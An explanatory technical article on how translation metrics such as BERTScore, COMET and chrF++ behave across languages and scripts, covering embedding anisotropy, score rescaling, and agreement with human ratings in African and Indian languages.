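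Anyone who has to score romanized output with an existing metric could first convert it to native script, where COMET's scores agree best with raters'. Pant and colleagues cite earlier work in which converting romanized Nepali comments to Devanagari helped multilingual classifiers. However, the conversion may add errors that lower the translation's score, or correct misspellings that a reader would have noticed. IndicXlit's first choice is wrong for roughly four words in ten on its published benchmark, so a user should check the converted text by hand before trusting any score based on it.

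## Why the same score means different things in different languages

Romanization barely changed COMET's average score for Marathi, but COMET then ranked the Marathi translations much less accurately. The average and the ranking reflect different properties of a metric. Calibration is whether the same score means the same quality in different languages or scripts. Sensitivity is how well a metric ranks outputs by quality within one language and script. A metric that scores every translation in one language too high by the same amount is badly calibrated, but it can still rank them correctly. A metric with random scores has no sensitivity, even if the scores average to the right value.

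Similarity scores are hard to compare across languages because unrelated sentences have no fixed score. Their cosine may be about 0.2 with one encoder and above 0.99 with another.

### Why unrelated texts can look similar

Suppose an encoder gives every text a vector with two parts: a part c of length 3 that all texts share, and an individual part of length 1 that depends on the content. Suppose also that all these parts are at right angles to one another. Two unrelated texts then have the vectors x = c + u and y = c + v. Perpendicular vectors have a dot product of 0, so only the shared part contributes:

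x · y = c · c + c · v + u · c + u · v = 9 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 9

The squared length of each vector is 3² + 1² = 10, so the cosine is 9/(√10 × √10) = 9/10. The texts score 0.9 although their content has nothing in common.

More generally, let the shared part have length s, and let q be the cosine between the two individual parts:

cos(x, y) = (s² + q) / (s² + 1)

With s = 3, two texts whose individual parts are half similar (q = 0.5) score 0.95, only slightly above the 0.90 for unrelated texts. If s is 2 in another language, half-similar texts score only 0.90. The scales differ even though the encoder represents the content equally well in both languages.

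### How similar random texts are in practice

Researchers call an embedding space anisotropic when its vectors tend to point in similar directions. They often measure this as the average cosine between randomly paired vectors, which is near 0 if the vectors spread evenly in all directions. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) measures it for whole sentences, using the mean of each sentence's token embeddings. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) measures it for single tokens. Both papers use Wikipedia text in the same six languages, and the table gives their results for each encoder's final layer. Multilingual S-BERT is XLM-RoBERTa trained further on translated sentences to produce better sentence embeddings.

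| | English | Spanish | Turkish | Arabic | Sundanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentences** | | | | | | |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Multilingual S-BERT | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| **Single tokens** | | | | | | |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
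| Multilingual BERT | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The choice of encoder affects similarity scores far more than the language does. XLM-RoBERTa gives random sentences nearly the maximum similarity in all six languages. For the other two encoders, similarity tends to be higher in languages with less pretraining text, though not consistently. It is much higher in Swahili than in Sundanese, which had even less text. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest poor data or tokenization as possible reasons but did not test either.

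Multilingual BERT's differences between languages almost disappear for single tokens. Averaging token vectors into a sentence vector probably explains part of this, because it preserves what the tokens share and partly cancels what they don't. If each token vector has a shared part of length s and an individual part of length 1, and the individual parts are perpendicular, then averaging n tokens shrinks the individual part to 1/√n. The cosine between unrelated sentences is then s²/(s² + 1/n), compared with s²/(s² + 1) for single tokens. A token similarity of 0.25 becomes 0.57 for sentences of four tokens and 0.77 for sentences of ten. The effect is weaker in real sentences, whose tokens are related, but longer texts, or texts split into more tokens, can still look more alike. The two studies also used different versions of multilingual BERT, so averaging isn't the only difference between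 them.

A single entry in the vectors can account for much of their similarity. The cosine of (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) is 100/101, or about 0.99, but without the first entry it is 0. Entries with consistently extreme values are called outlier dimensions. In XLM-RoBERTa's final layer, entry 588 contributes 0.89 of the average sentence similarity of 0.99. In English RoBERTa, two entries account for about 95% of the average token similarity.

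Similarity also depends on the layer. In multilingual BERT's eighth layer, two embedding dimensions contribute 0.55 of an average similarity of 0.73, while no outlier dimension in the final layer contributes more than 0.03. BERTScore often uses embeddings from a middle layer, so a similarity figure for the final layer may not apply to it.

Removing the shared directions can improve an encoder as well as lower its similarity scores. Hämmerl and colleagues used embeddings to find each sentence's translation among about 1,000 candidates. XLM-RoBERTa found 50.4% of the translations, and setting entry 588 to zero raised this to 53.0%. Whitening, which centers the vectors and evens out their spread in every direction, raised it to 70.0% and reduced average similarity almost to zero. But low anisotropy is not enough to make a good encoder. S-BERT found 85.2% without any adjustment, even though its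 average similarity was 0.35.

Rajaee and Pilehvar removed dominant directions from multilingual BERT and compared its similarity scores with human ratings of sentence pairs in the same language. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.518 to 0.643 in Arabic and from 0.608 to 0.720 in English. English gained nearly as much as Arabic, so these directions are not a sign that the encoder lacks knowledge of a particular language. Neither study tested the effect on BERTScore or COMET.

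### BERTScore's baseline rescaling

BERTScore counts only each token's best match, so two unrelated sentences score higher than the average similarity of their tokens. To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues estimate a baseline, b, for each combination of language and encoder. They pair random sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and average the BERTScores of one million such pairs. They then rescale each score:

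rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

The average for unrelated sentences becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. In the simple model above, b is s²/(s² + 1), and the formula returns exactly q, the similarity of the individual parts.

The same raw score can rescale to quite different values depending on the baseline b. The "cold rain" example gave a raw F1 of 0.824, which becomes 0.124/0.30, or about 0.41, if b is 0.70, but only 0.024/0.20, or 0.12, if b is 0.80. In the English example on PyPI, a raw F1 of 0.959 from roberta-large becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. With that encoder, 0.824 would be slightly below the average score for two unrelated English sentences.

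Rescaling doesn't fully calibrate the scores, because it aligns only the two ends of the scale. An encoder that places fewer synonyms close together in Swahili than in English could still score equally good paraphrases 0.4 in Swahili and 0.6 in English.

The baseline also depends on the kind of text. *Regional Tiny Stories* (Patil, Inamdar et al., 2025) used BERTScore to compare ten pairs of Bengali children's stories that a language model had written. The scores averaged 0.967, with a standard deviation of 0.012 and a range of 0.944 to 0.982. One pair scored 0.961 even though one story is about a boy visiting a waterfall with his friends and the other is about a girl drawing in a garden.

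Patil and colleagues interpret these scores as strong semantic equivalence. But they chose the stories at random, so the average is better read as a baseline for unrelated stories of this kind. With 0.967 as the baseline b, the ten rescaled scores would range from −0.70 to 0.45. Children's stories share simple vocabulary and familiar openings, so their baseline is probably higher than that of random web sentences. Judging whether 0.98 is a good score for a Bengali story would also require scores for real paraphrases.

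### Equal errors with unequal scores

Trained metrics, which convert embeddings into quality scores instead of reporting a cosine, also have calibration problems. *XQ-MEval* (2026) is a dataset for measuring these problems in translations from English into nine languages. Its developers started with human translations of 102 sentences into all nine languages. GPT-4o inserted serious errors, such as a missing phrase or a wrong meaning, and native speakers rejected unsuitable ones. The developers then combined the remaining errors to make translations with zero to five errors each. The table gives average scores for five of the languages. xCOMET is a later relative of COMET that also marks errors.

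| | COMET, 1 error | COMET, 3 errors | COMET, 5 errors | xCOMET, 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **French** | 86.49 | 74.45 | 64.79 | 51.27 |
| **German** | 87.39 | 75.75 | 64.36 | 73.95 |
| **Chinese** | 90.42 | 82.17 | 75.10 | 55.82 |
| **Lao** | 88.15 | 79.07 | 71.16 | 36.11 |
| **Sinhala** | 92.51 | 85.92 | 79.64 | 37.07 |

COMET gives Sinhala translations with five errors a higher average score than French translations with three. xCOMET has the opposite bias, scoring Sinhala well below French for the same number of errors. A fixed correction for Sinhala would therefore have to differ for each metric.

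The scores also fall at different rates. Going from one error to five lowers the COMET score by 21.7 points in French but only 12.9 in Sinhala. This doesn't prove that COMET is less sensitive in Sinhala, because smaller differences can still rank translations correctly if the scores also contain less random variation.

These are artificial translations, and three serious errors may not be equally damaging in every language. The dataset also had only one reviewer each for Sinhala, Lao and Vietnamese. However, its developers found similar differences between German and Russian when they grouped real translations by expert rating.

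### Why rescaling can't improve the order

Rescaling can correct calibration but can't restore lost sensitivity. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores preserves their order, including ties. Spearman's correlation and Kendall's τ depend only on that order, so neither can change.

The proof applies to one set of scores and one function. Using a different function for each language can change the order of outputs from different languages, as this invented example shows.

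| | Raw score | Baseline b | Rescaled score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language A, better output** | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 80 |
| **Language A, worse output** | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 40 |
| **Language B, better output** | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 90 |
| **Language B, worse output** | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 50 |

The raw scores rank both outputs in language A above both in language B. Rescaling makes the order of all four match the human ratings without changing the order within each language. A badly chosen pair of rescaling functions could just as easily make the pooled order worse.

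The proof also doesn't cover averages. Suppose one system's two outputs score 50 and 90, and another's both score 68. The first system leads by 70 to 68 on average. A strictly increasing function that maps 50 to 60, 68 to 75 and 90 to 88 puts it behind, 74 to 75. Curved transformations can therefore change system rankings even within one language. BERTScore's rescaling is linear, so the system with the higher average stays ahead.

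### COMET-QN: one distribution for every language and script

Salvin and Hingmire designed COMET-QN to make COMET scores comparable across languages and scripts. They group the scores from their romanization experiment into ten pools, one for each of five languages in each of two scripts. COMET-QN then replaces each score in three steps:

1. Rank the score within its pool, starting from the lowest.
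2. Divide the rank by n + 1, where n is the number of scores in the pool. This gives a position between 0 and 1.
3. Look up the score at that position in a reference distribution, which combines the native-script scores of all five languages.

Salvin and Hingmire demonstrate the calculation with five romanized Gujarati translations:

| Rank | Position | Raw COMET | COMET-QN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 71.07 | 68.21 |
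| 2 | 2/6 | 76.41 | 77.27 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 78.14 | 83.14 |
| 4 | 4/6 | 78.24 | 87.58 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 80.33 | 91.48 |

The third and fourth raw scores are only 0.10 points apart, but their COMET-QN scores differ by 4.44. In a pool of 1,400 translations, adjacent ranks would have much closer scores. Still, a COMET-QN score shows only how a translation ranks in its pool, so its meaning depends on the other translations there.

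COMET-QN raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings across all ten pools from 0.300 to 0.399. Agreement within each language and script was unchanged to four decimal places, as the proof implies. COMET-QN also eliminated the 8.14-point average difference between native and romanized scores.

The method assumes that every pool contains translations of similar quality. In the experiment, this holds for two scripts of one language because both pools contain the same translations with the same ratings. It doesn't hold across languages, since annotators gave the worst severity grade to 661 of the 1,400 Marathi translations but only 35 of the Gujarati ones. COMET-QN gives all five languages the same average despite such differences in quality.

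Suppose raters give three Gujarati translations 70, 80 and 90 points and three Hindi ones 20, 30 and 40, and COMET orders both sets correctly. COMET-QN assigns the same three scores to each set, so the Hindi translation that raters gave 40 points scores higher than the Gujarati one they gave 70.

Salvin and Hingmire acknowledge that COMET-QN would erase a real difference in quality, and advise using it only within one dataset and domain. This restriction isn't enough, because their five languages come from one dataset with the same English sources and could still differ in quality. The rise in pooled agreement doesn't settle the matter, because it includes comparisons between scripts, where the assumption holds, and gains there could hide losses in comparisons between languages. Measuring pooled agreement for the five native-script pools alone, before and after the mapping, would test this.

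Salvin and Hingmire also tried four corrections that align each language's romanized scores with its own native-script scores. The simplest adds a constant for each language. On the held-out half of the data, the corrections raised pooled agreement among romanized translations from 0.160 to between 0.280 and 0.301. Average agreement within languages stayed at 0.310 for three of them and was 0.309 for the fourth, which can create ties. None of the corrections assumes that translations into all languages are equally good, but they all keep any bias between languages that COMET already has in native script.

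Users of COMET-QN must also pool the outputs of all the systems they want to compare. Mapping each system's outputs separately would give every system almost the same average and hide any difference between them.

### Comparisons that remain sound

Comparing systems within one language and script doesn't require calibration across languages. If the systems translate the same test set and the metric uses the same encoder and settings, their scores are on the same scale. The result then depends on how sensitive the metric is in that language.

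**Averaging raw scores across languages** is riskier. If every system covers the same languages, a constant bonus for one language raises all the averages equally and doesn't affect the ranking, but differences in how fast scores fall as errors increase do. In XQ-MEval, each additional error lowers the COMET score by about 5.4 points in French and 3.2 in Sinhala. A system that makes one fewer error per sentence than another in French but one and a half more in Sinhala would still have a slightly higher average. If the systems cover different languages, a constant bonus also distorts the ranking.

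**Averaging ranks** avoids both problems. The evaluator ranks the systems separately in each language, then averages each system's ranks. But this gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one, and a language in which the metric is not very sensitive adds mostly noise.

To compare quality between languages, an evaluator needs a reference outside the metric, such as human ratings. If raters using the same protocol give equal ratings to French translations that score 74 and Sinhala translations that score 86, the evaluator can treat those two scores as equivalent for that metric and kind of text. The evaluator must also check separately that the raters are similarly strict in both languages.

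Translations with known errors are another possible anchor. *XQ-MEval* calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a metric's scores in each language, using equal numbers of translations with zero to five errors, and then converts each score to (score − μ)/σ. This resembles COMET-QN but controls the quality of each language's translations instead of assuming that it is equal across languages. For COMET across nine languages, this conversion raised the Kendall correlation with the number of errors from 0.42 to 0.48 on single translations. In a small test on real German and Spanish translations, another metric's correlation with the expert ranking of systems rose only from 0.451 to 0.468.

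### Why a high similarity needs a control

With XLM-RoBERTa, random sentences have an average similarity of 0.995 in Swahili and 0.997 in English. The high Swahili value therefore isn't evidence of a problem specific to Swahili, but an evaluator who measured only Swahili might conclude that the encoder can't tell Swahili sentences apart.

Encoders that work well can have high average similarities even in the language they were trained on. Random pairs of English tokens have an average cosine of 0.77 in RoBERTa and 0.34 in English BERT, yet BERTScore uses a version of RoBERTa as its default for English. Similarity figures for Hausa and Fongbe therefore also need controls from English and another language in which the encoder is known to work well. The controls should use the same layer, the same way of combining tokens, and similar texts.

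With such controls, multilingual BERT's 0.69 for Swahili is a little higher than its 0.49 for English and 0.56 for Spanish. S-BERT's gap is much larger, with 0.59 for Swahili, 0.17 for English and 0.19 for Spanish. These gaps are good reasons to test both encoders further on Swahili, but they don't show how well either one separates good outputs from bad ones.

A more informative test compares unrelated pairs with paraphrases. Suppose unrelated pairs average 0.950 in one encoder, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and paraphrases average 0.970. The averages are ten standard deviations apart, so the encoder distinguishes the two groups easily. If unrelated pairs average 0.50 in another encoder, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and paraphrases average 0.60, many unrelated pairs will score higher than paraphrases. The second encoder is worse at this task despite its much lower average similarity.

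Controls can also expose faults in software. Patil and colleagues scored stories with ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases. All ten Bengali story pairs scored exactly 0, while English stories averaged 0.29 for single words. They attribute the zeros to Bengali's many word forms and flexible word order. But one Bengali pair had a BLEU score of 0.421, which is impossible without shared words. The ROUGE program more likely discarded the Bengali characters, as a widely used ROUGE package does by default. Scoring a Bengali story against itself would have revealed the fault, because the correct score is 1.

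## Agreement with human ratings in low-resource translation

To find out whether a metric ranks better translations above worse ones in a given language, researchers have to compare its scores with human ratings, because similarity controls and rescaled scores can't show this. Few have made that comparison outside the best-resourced languages. Where they have, trained metrics such as COMET often agreed with human ratings no better than the surface metric chrF did.

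### Ten African languages

In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of agreement with human ratings. They took 1,500 sentences from the news site Global Voices and collected translations into 12 African languages from up to six systems, including Google Translate, GPT-4o and two small open models. They added Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, with Portuguese source texts. Two native speakers per language rated how well the translations preserved the meaning, from 0 to 100. The test excludes Igbo, Zulu and Lingala because their raters agreed too little, and has 930 to 1,210 translations for each of the other ten languages.

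Three of the metrics in the comparison share COMET's basic design. COMET-22 uses XLM-RoBERTa and was trained on ratings that include no African languages. AfriCOMET, from 2024, was also trained only on ratings for non-African languages, but its encoder is a version of XLM-RoBERTa with further pretraining on African languages. The version in this test covers 76 languages. SSA-COMET keeps that encoder and adds about 50,000 of the new ratings for African languages to the training data.

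The table gives the Spearman correlation with human ratings of individual translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose language model that received five rated examples for each language.

| | chrF++ | COMET-22 | AfriCOMET | SSA-COMET | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amharic** | 0.441 | 0.548 | 0.588 | 0.597 | 0.605 |
| **Hausa** | 0.402 | 0.405 | 0.465 | 0.459 | 0.471 |
| **Kikuyu** | 0.599 | 0.263 | 0.492 | 0.715 | 0.735 |
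| **Kinyarwanda** | 0.459 | 0.335 | 0.507 | 0.584 | 0.528 |
| **Luo** | 0.612 | 0.361 | 0.616 | 0.689 | 0.782 |
| **Twi** | 0.502 | 0.328 | 0.527 | 0.649 | 0.710 |
| **Yorùbá** | 0.436 | 0.349 | 0.442 | 0.489 | 0.524 |
| **Ewe** | 0.426 | 0.330 | 0.443 | 0.599 | 0.658 |
| **Wolof** | 0.572 | 0.304 | 0.493 | 0.664 | 0.750 |
| **Emakhuwa** | 0.414 | 0.198 | 0.238 | 0.280 | 0.487 |
| **Average** | 0.486 | 0.342 | 0.481 | 0.573 | 0.625 |

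COMET-22 clearly outperformed chrF++ only in Amharic. The two were level in Hausa, and chrF++ did better in the other eight languages. On average, even BLEU (0.374) matched human ratings better than COMET-22 did.

Li and colleagues' data cleaning somewhat favored chrF++. To exclude unreliable ratings, they removed translations with human ratings in the top fifth and chrF scores in the bottom fifth, or the reverse. Removing these largest disagreements raises chrF++'s measured agreement with the raters. Judging by the size of the final dataset, all the filters together removed at most about an eighth of the ratings in every language except Emakhuwa. The filtering is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one in Kikuyu, but it could explain why chrF++ matched AfriCOMET.

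WMT's 2025 comparison included a challenge set from the same project, with about 12,800 ratings in 11 language pairs. Lavie and colleagues report that most metrics had correlations below 0.4 on this set, and that chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained entry.

### What the encoder added and what the ratings added

The average correlation with human ratings was 0.139 higher for AfriCOMET than for COMET-22. Neither metric was trained on African ratings, so AfriCOMET's regional encoder probably accounts for most of this gain, although the two metrics' training ratings also differ somewhat. SSA-COMET uses the same encoder as AfriCOMET but was trained on African ratings, which raised the correlation by another 0.092.

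Li and colleagues also trained a multi-task version of each metric. This version scores each translation against the source, against the reference and against both together, then averages the three scores. The African ratings gave almost the same gain in the multi-task versions.

| | Single-task | Multi-task |
|---|---|---|
| **AfriCOMET (no African ratings)** | 0.481 | 0.538 |
| **SSA-COMET (with African ratings)** | 0.573 | 0.626 |
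| **Gain from the ratings** | 0.092 | 0.088 |

Both gains varied widely by language. The regional encoder added 0.255 in Luo and 0.229 in Kikuyu, but only 0.060 in Hausa and 0.040 in Amharic, both of which XLM-RoBERTa already covers. The African ratings added 0.223 in Kikuyu and 0.171 in Wolof, and almost nothing in Hausa or Amharic.

Emakhuwa is missing from both the regional encoder's pretraining data and the training ratings. Li and colleagues attribute the trained metrics' weak agreement with human ratings in Emakhuwa to the encoder, and AfriCOMET's results support this explanation. AfriCOMET was trained without ratings for any of the ten languages, yet it reached at least 0.442 in the other nine and only 0.238 in Emakhuwa. The Emakhuwa ratings can't be mere noise, because chrF++ reached 0.414 on them, more than any trained metric. For a language that no available encoder covers, chrF++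 is therefore a better starting point than a trained metric.

A single-task SSA-COMET trained only on the African ratings averaged 0.577, slightly higher than one trained on both African and non-African ratings. But adding the non-African ratings raised the multi-task version's average from 0.586 to 0.626.

Gemini matched the best version of SSA-COMET but required much more computation. Removing the reference translation lowered Gemini's average only from 0.625 to 0.603, while the average for MetricX-24, a trained metric, fell from 0.555 to 0.447. But the prompted models did much worse without the five rated examples, so they too need at least a few ratings in the target language.

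### Indian languages

Trained metrics have done better in the larger Indian languages. The main evidence is IndicMT Eval, the 2023 benchmark that Salvin and Hingmire later romanized. In native script, COMET-22 agreed with the benchmark's human raters better than chrF did in all five languages. XLM-RoBERTa was pretrained on all five, which probably explains much of the contrast with Kikuyu or Wolof.

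Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages*, built a much larger dataset and a trained metric called COMTAIL. They collected more than a million ratings of translations from English and Hindi. After averaging and filtering, 221,941 rated items remained, covering 13 Indian languages and 21 translation directions. Raters scored translations from 0 to 100 on a scale with seven labeled points.

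The raters worked from the source text, so they needed good English or Hindi as well as the target language. Ahsan and colleagues gave every candidate a reading test in the source language and accepted those who answered at least six of ten questions correctly.

COMTAIL uses COMET's design and has versions that work with and without a reference translation. Ahsan and colleagues report that the best versions clearly outperform earlier metrics on translations that involve an Indian language. This agrees with the SSA-COMET result that ratings in the target languages help. Earlier work had also improved COMET by fine-tuning it on the much smaller IndicMT Eval data.

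Three of COMTAIL's languages (Kashmiri, Dogri and Sindhi) have little or no digital presence, so they are a good test of whether human ratings can make up for missing pretraining text. Emakhuwa can't be used to test this because it lacked both ratings and pretraining text.

### Bhojpuri at WMT25

The two low-resource target languages in WMT's 2025 comparison were Bhojpuri (spoken in India and Nepal) and Maasai (Kenya and Tanzania). For both, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* relied on chrF++ alone because the model-based metrics disagreed so much.

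The human ratings later supported this choice for Bhojpuri. The table compares Bhojpuri with the average of the 14 language pairs that had references. The segment columns give pairwise accuracy, and the system columns give soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how much certainty the metric scores and human ratings provide that one system beats another. A perfect metric would score 1 on both.

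| | Segments, 14 pairs | Segments, Bhojpuri | Systems, 14 pairs | Systems, Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **YiSi-1** | 0.558 | 0.672 | 0.791 | 0.845 |
| **chrF** | 0.554 | 0.665 | 0.789 | 0.847 |
| **BERTScore** | 0.553 | 0.665 | 0.770 | 0.868 |
| **COMET-22** | 0.539 | 0.611 | 0.709 | 0.712 |
| **MetricX-25** | 0.530 | 0.552 | 0.711 | 0.647 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.489 | 0.563 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
| **Claude 4** | 0.352 | 0.348 | 0.833 | 0.774 |

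Large language models were best at ranking systems across the 14 pairs, but in Bhojpuri the three metrics not trained on ratings did best at both levels. A second set of human ratings gave the same result at the system level, with 0.922 for BERTScore, 0.858 for chrF, 0.823 for GPT-4.1 and 0.772 for COMET-22.

YiSi-1, BERTScore and COMET-22 all used XLM-RoBERTa for Bhojpuri, so the choice of encoder can't explain COMET's lower results. Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi and shares its script, so XLM-RoBERTa probably recognizes many Bhojpuri words. Token-matching metrics may do worse in a language without such a well-resourced relative.

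### Why the trained metrics fell behind

Lavie and colleagues suggest several reasons for the unusual results besides the longer and harder texts. Trained metrics do worse on kinds of text that weren't in their training data. They also tend to reproduce the typical translation quality for each language, so they are likely to give translations into a low-resource language lower and more variable scores.

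Some of the translation systems had also been trained to optimize COMET or a similar metric, which leads COMET to overrate their output. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems likely to have been trained this way, COMET-22's average for ranking systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BERTScore at 0.764, while chrF barely changed. Much of COMET's deficit at ranking systems over the 14 language pairs was therefore due to the inclusion of these systems. The analysis doesn't cover individual segments or give separate results for Bhojpuri.

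Some systems also answered in the wrong language or script, producing a mixture of languages for Bhojpuri, standard Arabic for Egyptian Arabic, or Latin letters for Cyrillic Serbian. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could flag catastrophic translations, which they defined as those rated below 10 out of 100, using the best possible cutoff for each metric. In Bhojpuri, the F1 score was 78% for the second human rater, 58% for COMETKiwi, 51% for BERTScore, 36% for chrF and 30% for COMET-22. Because chrF was only a little better than COMET-22 at this task, catching catastrophic output can't be the main reason for chrF's lead over COMET-22.

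Good references helped the surface and token-matching metrics. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which raters ranked the human reference above every system with three in which they ranked it in the middle. With the weaker references, accuracy at ranking systems was 0.148 lower for BERTScore and 0.152 lower for chrF, but only 0.043 lower for COMET-22. Three pairs is a small sample, and YiSi-1 had one of its best results, 0.899, on one of them, Czech to German. Still, professional translators wrote the Bhojpuri references from scratch, and chrF and BERTScore probably won't do as well in a project with poorer references.

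The WMT 2026 metrics task focuses on judging translations in context, so its results will not be directly comparable with those of 2025.

### Maasai

The Maasai test excluded metrics that require a reference because the references weren't ready in time. Of the remaining metrics, GEMBA-v2, which prompts a small version of GPT-4.1, ranked the systems best, with a score of 0.682. COMETKiwi (0.422) and MetricX-25 (0.437) both did worse than a control (0.546) that receives only the English source, not the translation.

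On single segments, most metrics had the same accuracy, 0.489, which is almost certainly the share of pairs that the raters scored equally. The procedure gives each metric the tie threshold that maximizes its accuracy, and for a metric with no useful information, that threshold makes every pair a tie. Only a few metrics did noticeably better, led by Claude 4 at 0.555 and GPT-4.1 at 0.543.

Even that small advantage is doubtful. In the second set of ratings, the floor was 0.673, and GPT-4.1 didn't exceed it. The system results also changed, with GEMBA-v2 falling from 0.682 to 0.558 and COMETKiwi rising from 0.422 to 0.549. Raters often marked an entire Maasai segment as an error, in many cases because the system had made up the text. When most outputs are unusable, a metric has little difference in quality to detect. The test gives no good reason to trust any of these metrics for Maasai.

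### Hausa and Fongbe

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) compares four language models on translation from English. The automatic scores cover 2,500 sentences per language. Three raters per language also judged 50 sentences from three of the models on a five-point scale. Qwen, the fourth model, received only automatic scores because its surface scores were so low. XLM-RoBERTa's pretraining data includes Hausa but not Fongbe, a language of Benin with about 2.3 million speakers.

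| | Human rating (of 5) | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET-22 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fongbe** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.20 | 7.18 | 18.63 | 0.356 | 0.880 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.05 | 1.87 | 9.00 | 0.375 | 0.860 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.03 | 4.97 | 15.60 | 0.365 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 0.53 | 5.30 | 0.432 | 0.832 |
| **Hausa** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.46 | 14.19 | 38.37 | 0.587 | 0.876 |
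| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.19 | 15.75 | 40.39 | 0.597 | 0.878 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.37 | 13.51 | 38.50 | 0.584 | 0.877 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 2.20 | 20.73 | 0.450 | 0.845 |

COMET-22 ranked Qwen first of four systems in Fongbe, although Qwen had the lowest BLEU and chrF++ scores. Qwen may have written in another language, since COMET can give fairly high scores to text in the wrong language, but the study didn't test this. Nobody rated Qwen's translations. Among the systems that were rated, Gemini received 99% of the votes for best system, but COMET ranked it last. COMET-22 is therefore a poor choice for Fongbe.

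The study's main claim is that the surface metrics agree perfectly with raters in Fongbe (a Spearman correlation of 1.0) but only weakly in Hausa (0.5). However, the rankings it lists give a correlation of 0.5 for Fongbe too. With three systems and no ties, Spearman's formula simplifies to 1 − Σd²/4, where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. In Fongbe, the raters ranked the systems Gemini, GPT-4o, Claude, while BLEU and chrF++ both ranked them Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o. The differences are 0, 1 and 1, so the correlation is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

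In Hausa, the raters ranked GPT-4o first, Claude second and Gemini third, while chrF++ ranked Claude first, Gemini second and GPT-4o third. The ranks differ by 2, 1 and 1, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6/4, or −0.5. Adjovi and colleagues say they calculated their correlations from the 50 rated sentences, where the metrics may have ranked the systems differently. But the rankings they use to explain those correlations come from the 2,500 sentences and give 0.5 and −0.5.

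None of these values is informative. GPT-4o and Claude differ by only 0.02 points in the Fongbe ratings, so their order is nearly random. In Hausa, Gemini leads GPT-4o by 0.13 chrF++ points, but GPT-4o is ahead on a larger sample of 10,000 sentences, which changes the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5. A random ranking of three systems matches the raters' order one time in six, so even a correlation of 1.0 couldn't be statistically significant, although the paper marks it as significant.

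A better-supported finding is that all the metrics scored Claude above GPT-4o in Hausa, though only slightly, while the raters preferred GPT-4o. Lavie and colleagues estimated how large the gap between two systems' metric scores must be for an 80% chance that human ratings also support the difference. Their threshold comes from 14 other language pairs, so it is only a rough guide for Hausa.

| | Claude's lead over GPT-4o in Hausa | Gap needed at WMT25 |
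|---|---|---|
| **BLEU** | 1.56 | 3.0 |
| **chrF++ (WMT25: chrF)** | 2.02 | 2.8 |
| **COMET-22** | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| **BERTScore** | 0.002 | 0.014 |

All four gaps are too small. Adjovi and colleagues found the difference in BLEU highly significant on 10,000 sentences, which means Claude would probably score higher on BLEU again on other sentences of the same kind, but doesn't make human raters any more likely to prefer Claude's translations.

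Poor references add further uncertainty. The study took its references from sentence pairs that programs had found on the web. In a check of 50 pairs, the average quality was 2.94 out of 5. One supposed Fongbe reference was Chinese in Latin letters, and another was garbled characters. A correct Fongbe translation would score close to zero against either. Adjovi and colleagues filtered such references out of the human evaluation but kept them for the automatic scores.

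They also recommend against BERTScore because random sentences in both languages had similarities above 0.99 in XLM-RoBERTa, a pattern they call embedding collapse. They did not test English as a control, and random English sentences are just as similar in that encoder. BERTScore still ranked Qwen last in both languages, so it was evidently still somewhat sensitive to translation quality.

Their advice to use at least 2,500 sentences also rests on weak evidence, largely Claude's BLEU score in Hausa, which was 2.84 on 1,000 sentences and 14.91 on 10,000. Random sampling would hardly produce such a large difference, so a technical fault, such as missing or misaligned translations, is more likely.

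### From Indian languages into English

COMET-22 did much better in *VakyArth*, a benchmark of colloquial Indian-language text. Four models translated 104 items, 23 to 31 per language, and native speakers rated the translations. COMET-22's pooled Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.860. Its correlations within each language were somewhat lower, but still higher than those of the newer xCOMET and MetricX in all four languages.

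| | COMET-22 | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hindi** | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| **Punjabi** | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| **Tamil** | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| **Malayalam** | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The benchmark's developers suspect that the newer metrics, which they describe as optimized for formal translation, are less accurate on colloquial and code-mixed text. The result is a reason not to assume that a newer metric is always better, but it is less secure for Malayalam, where xCOMET has a much higher Pearson correlation (0.85 against 0.68).

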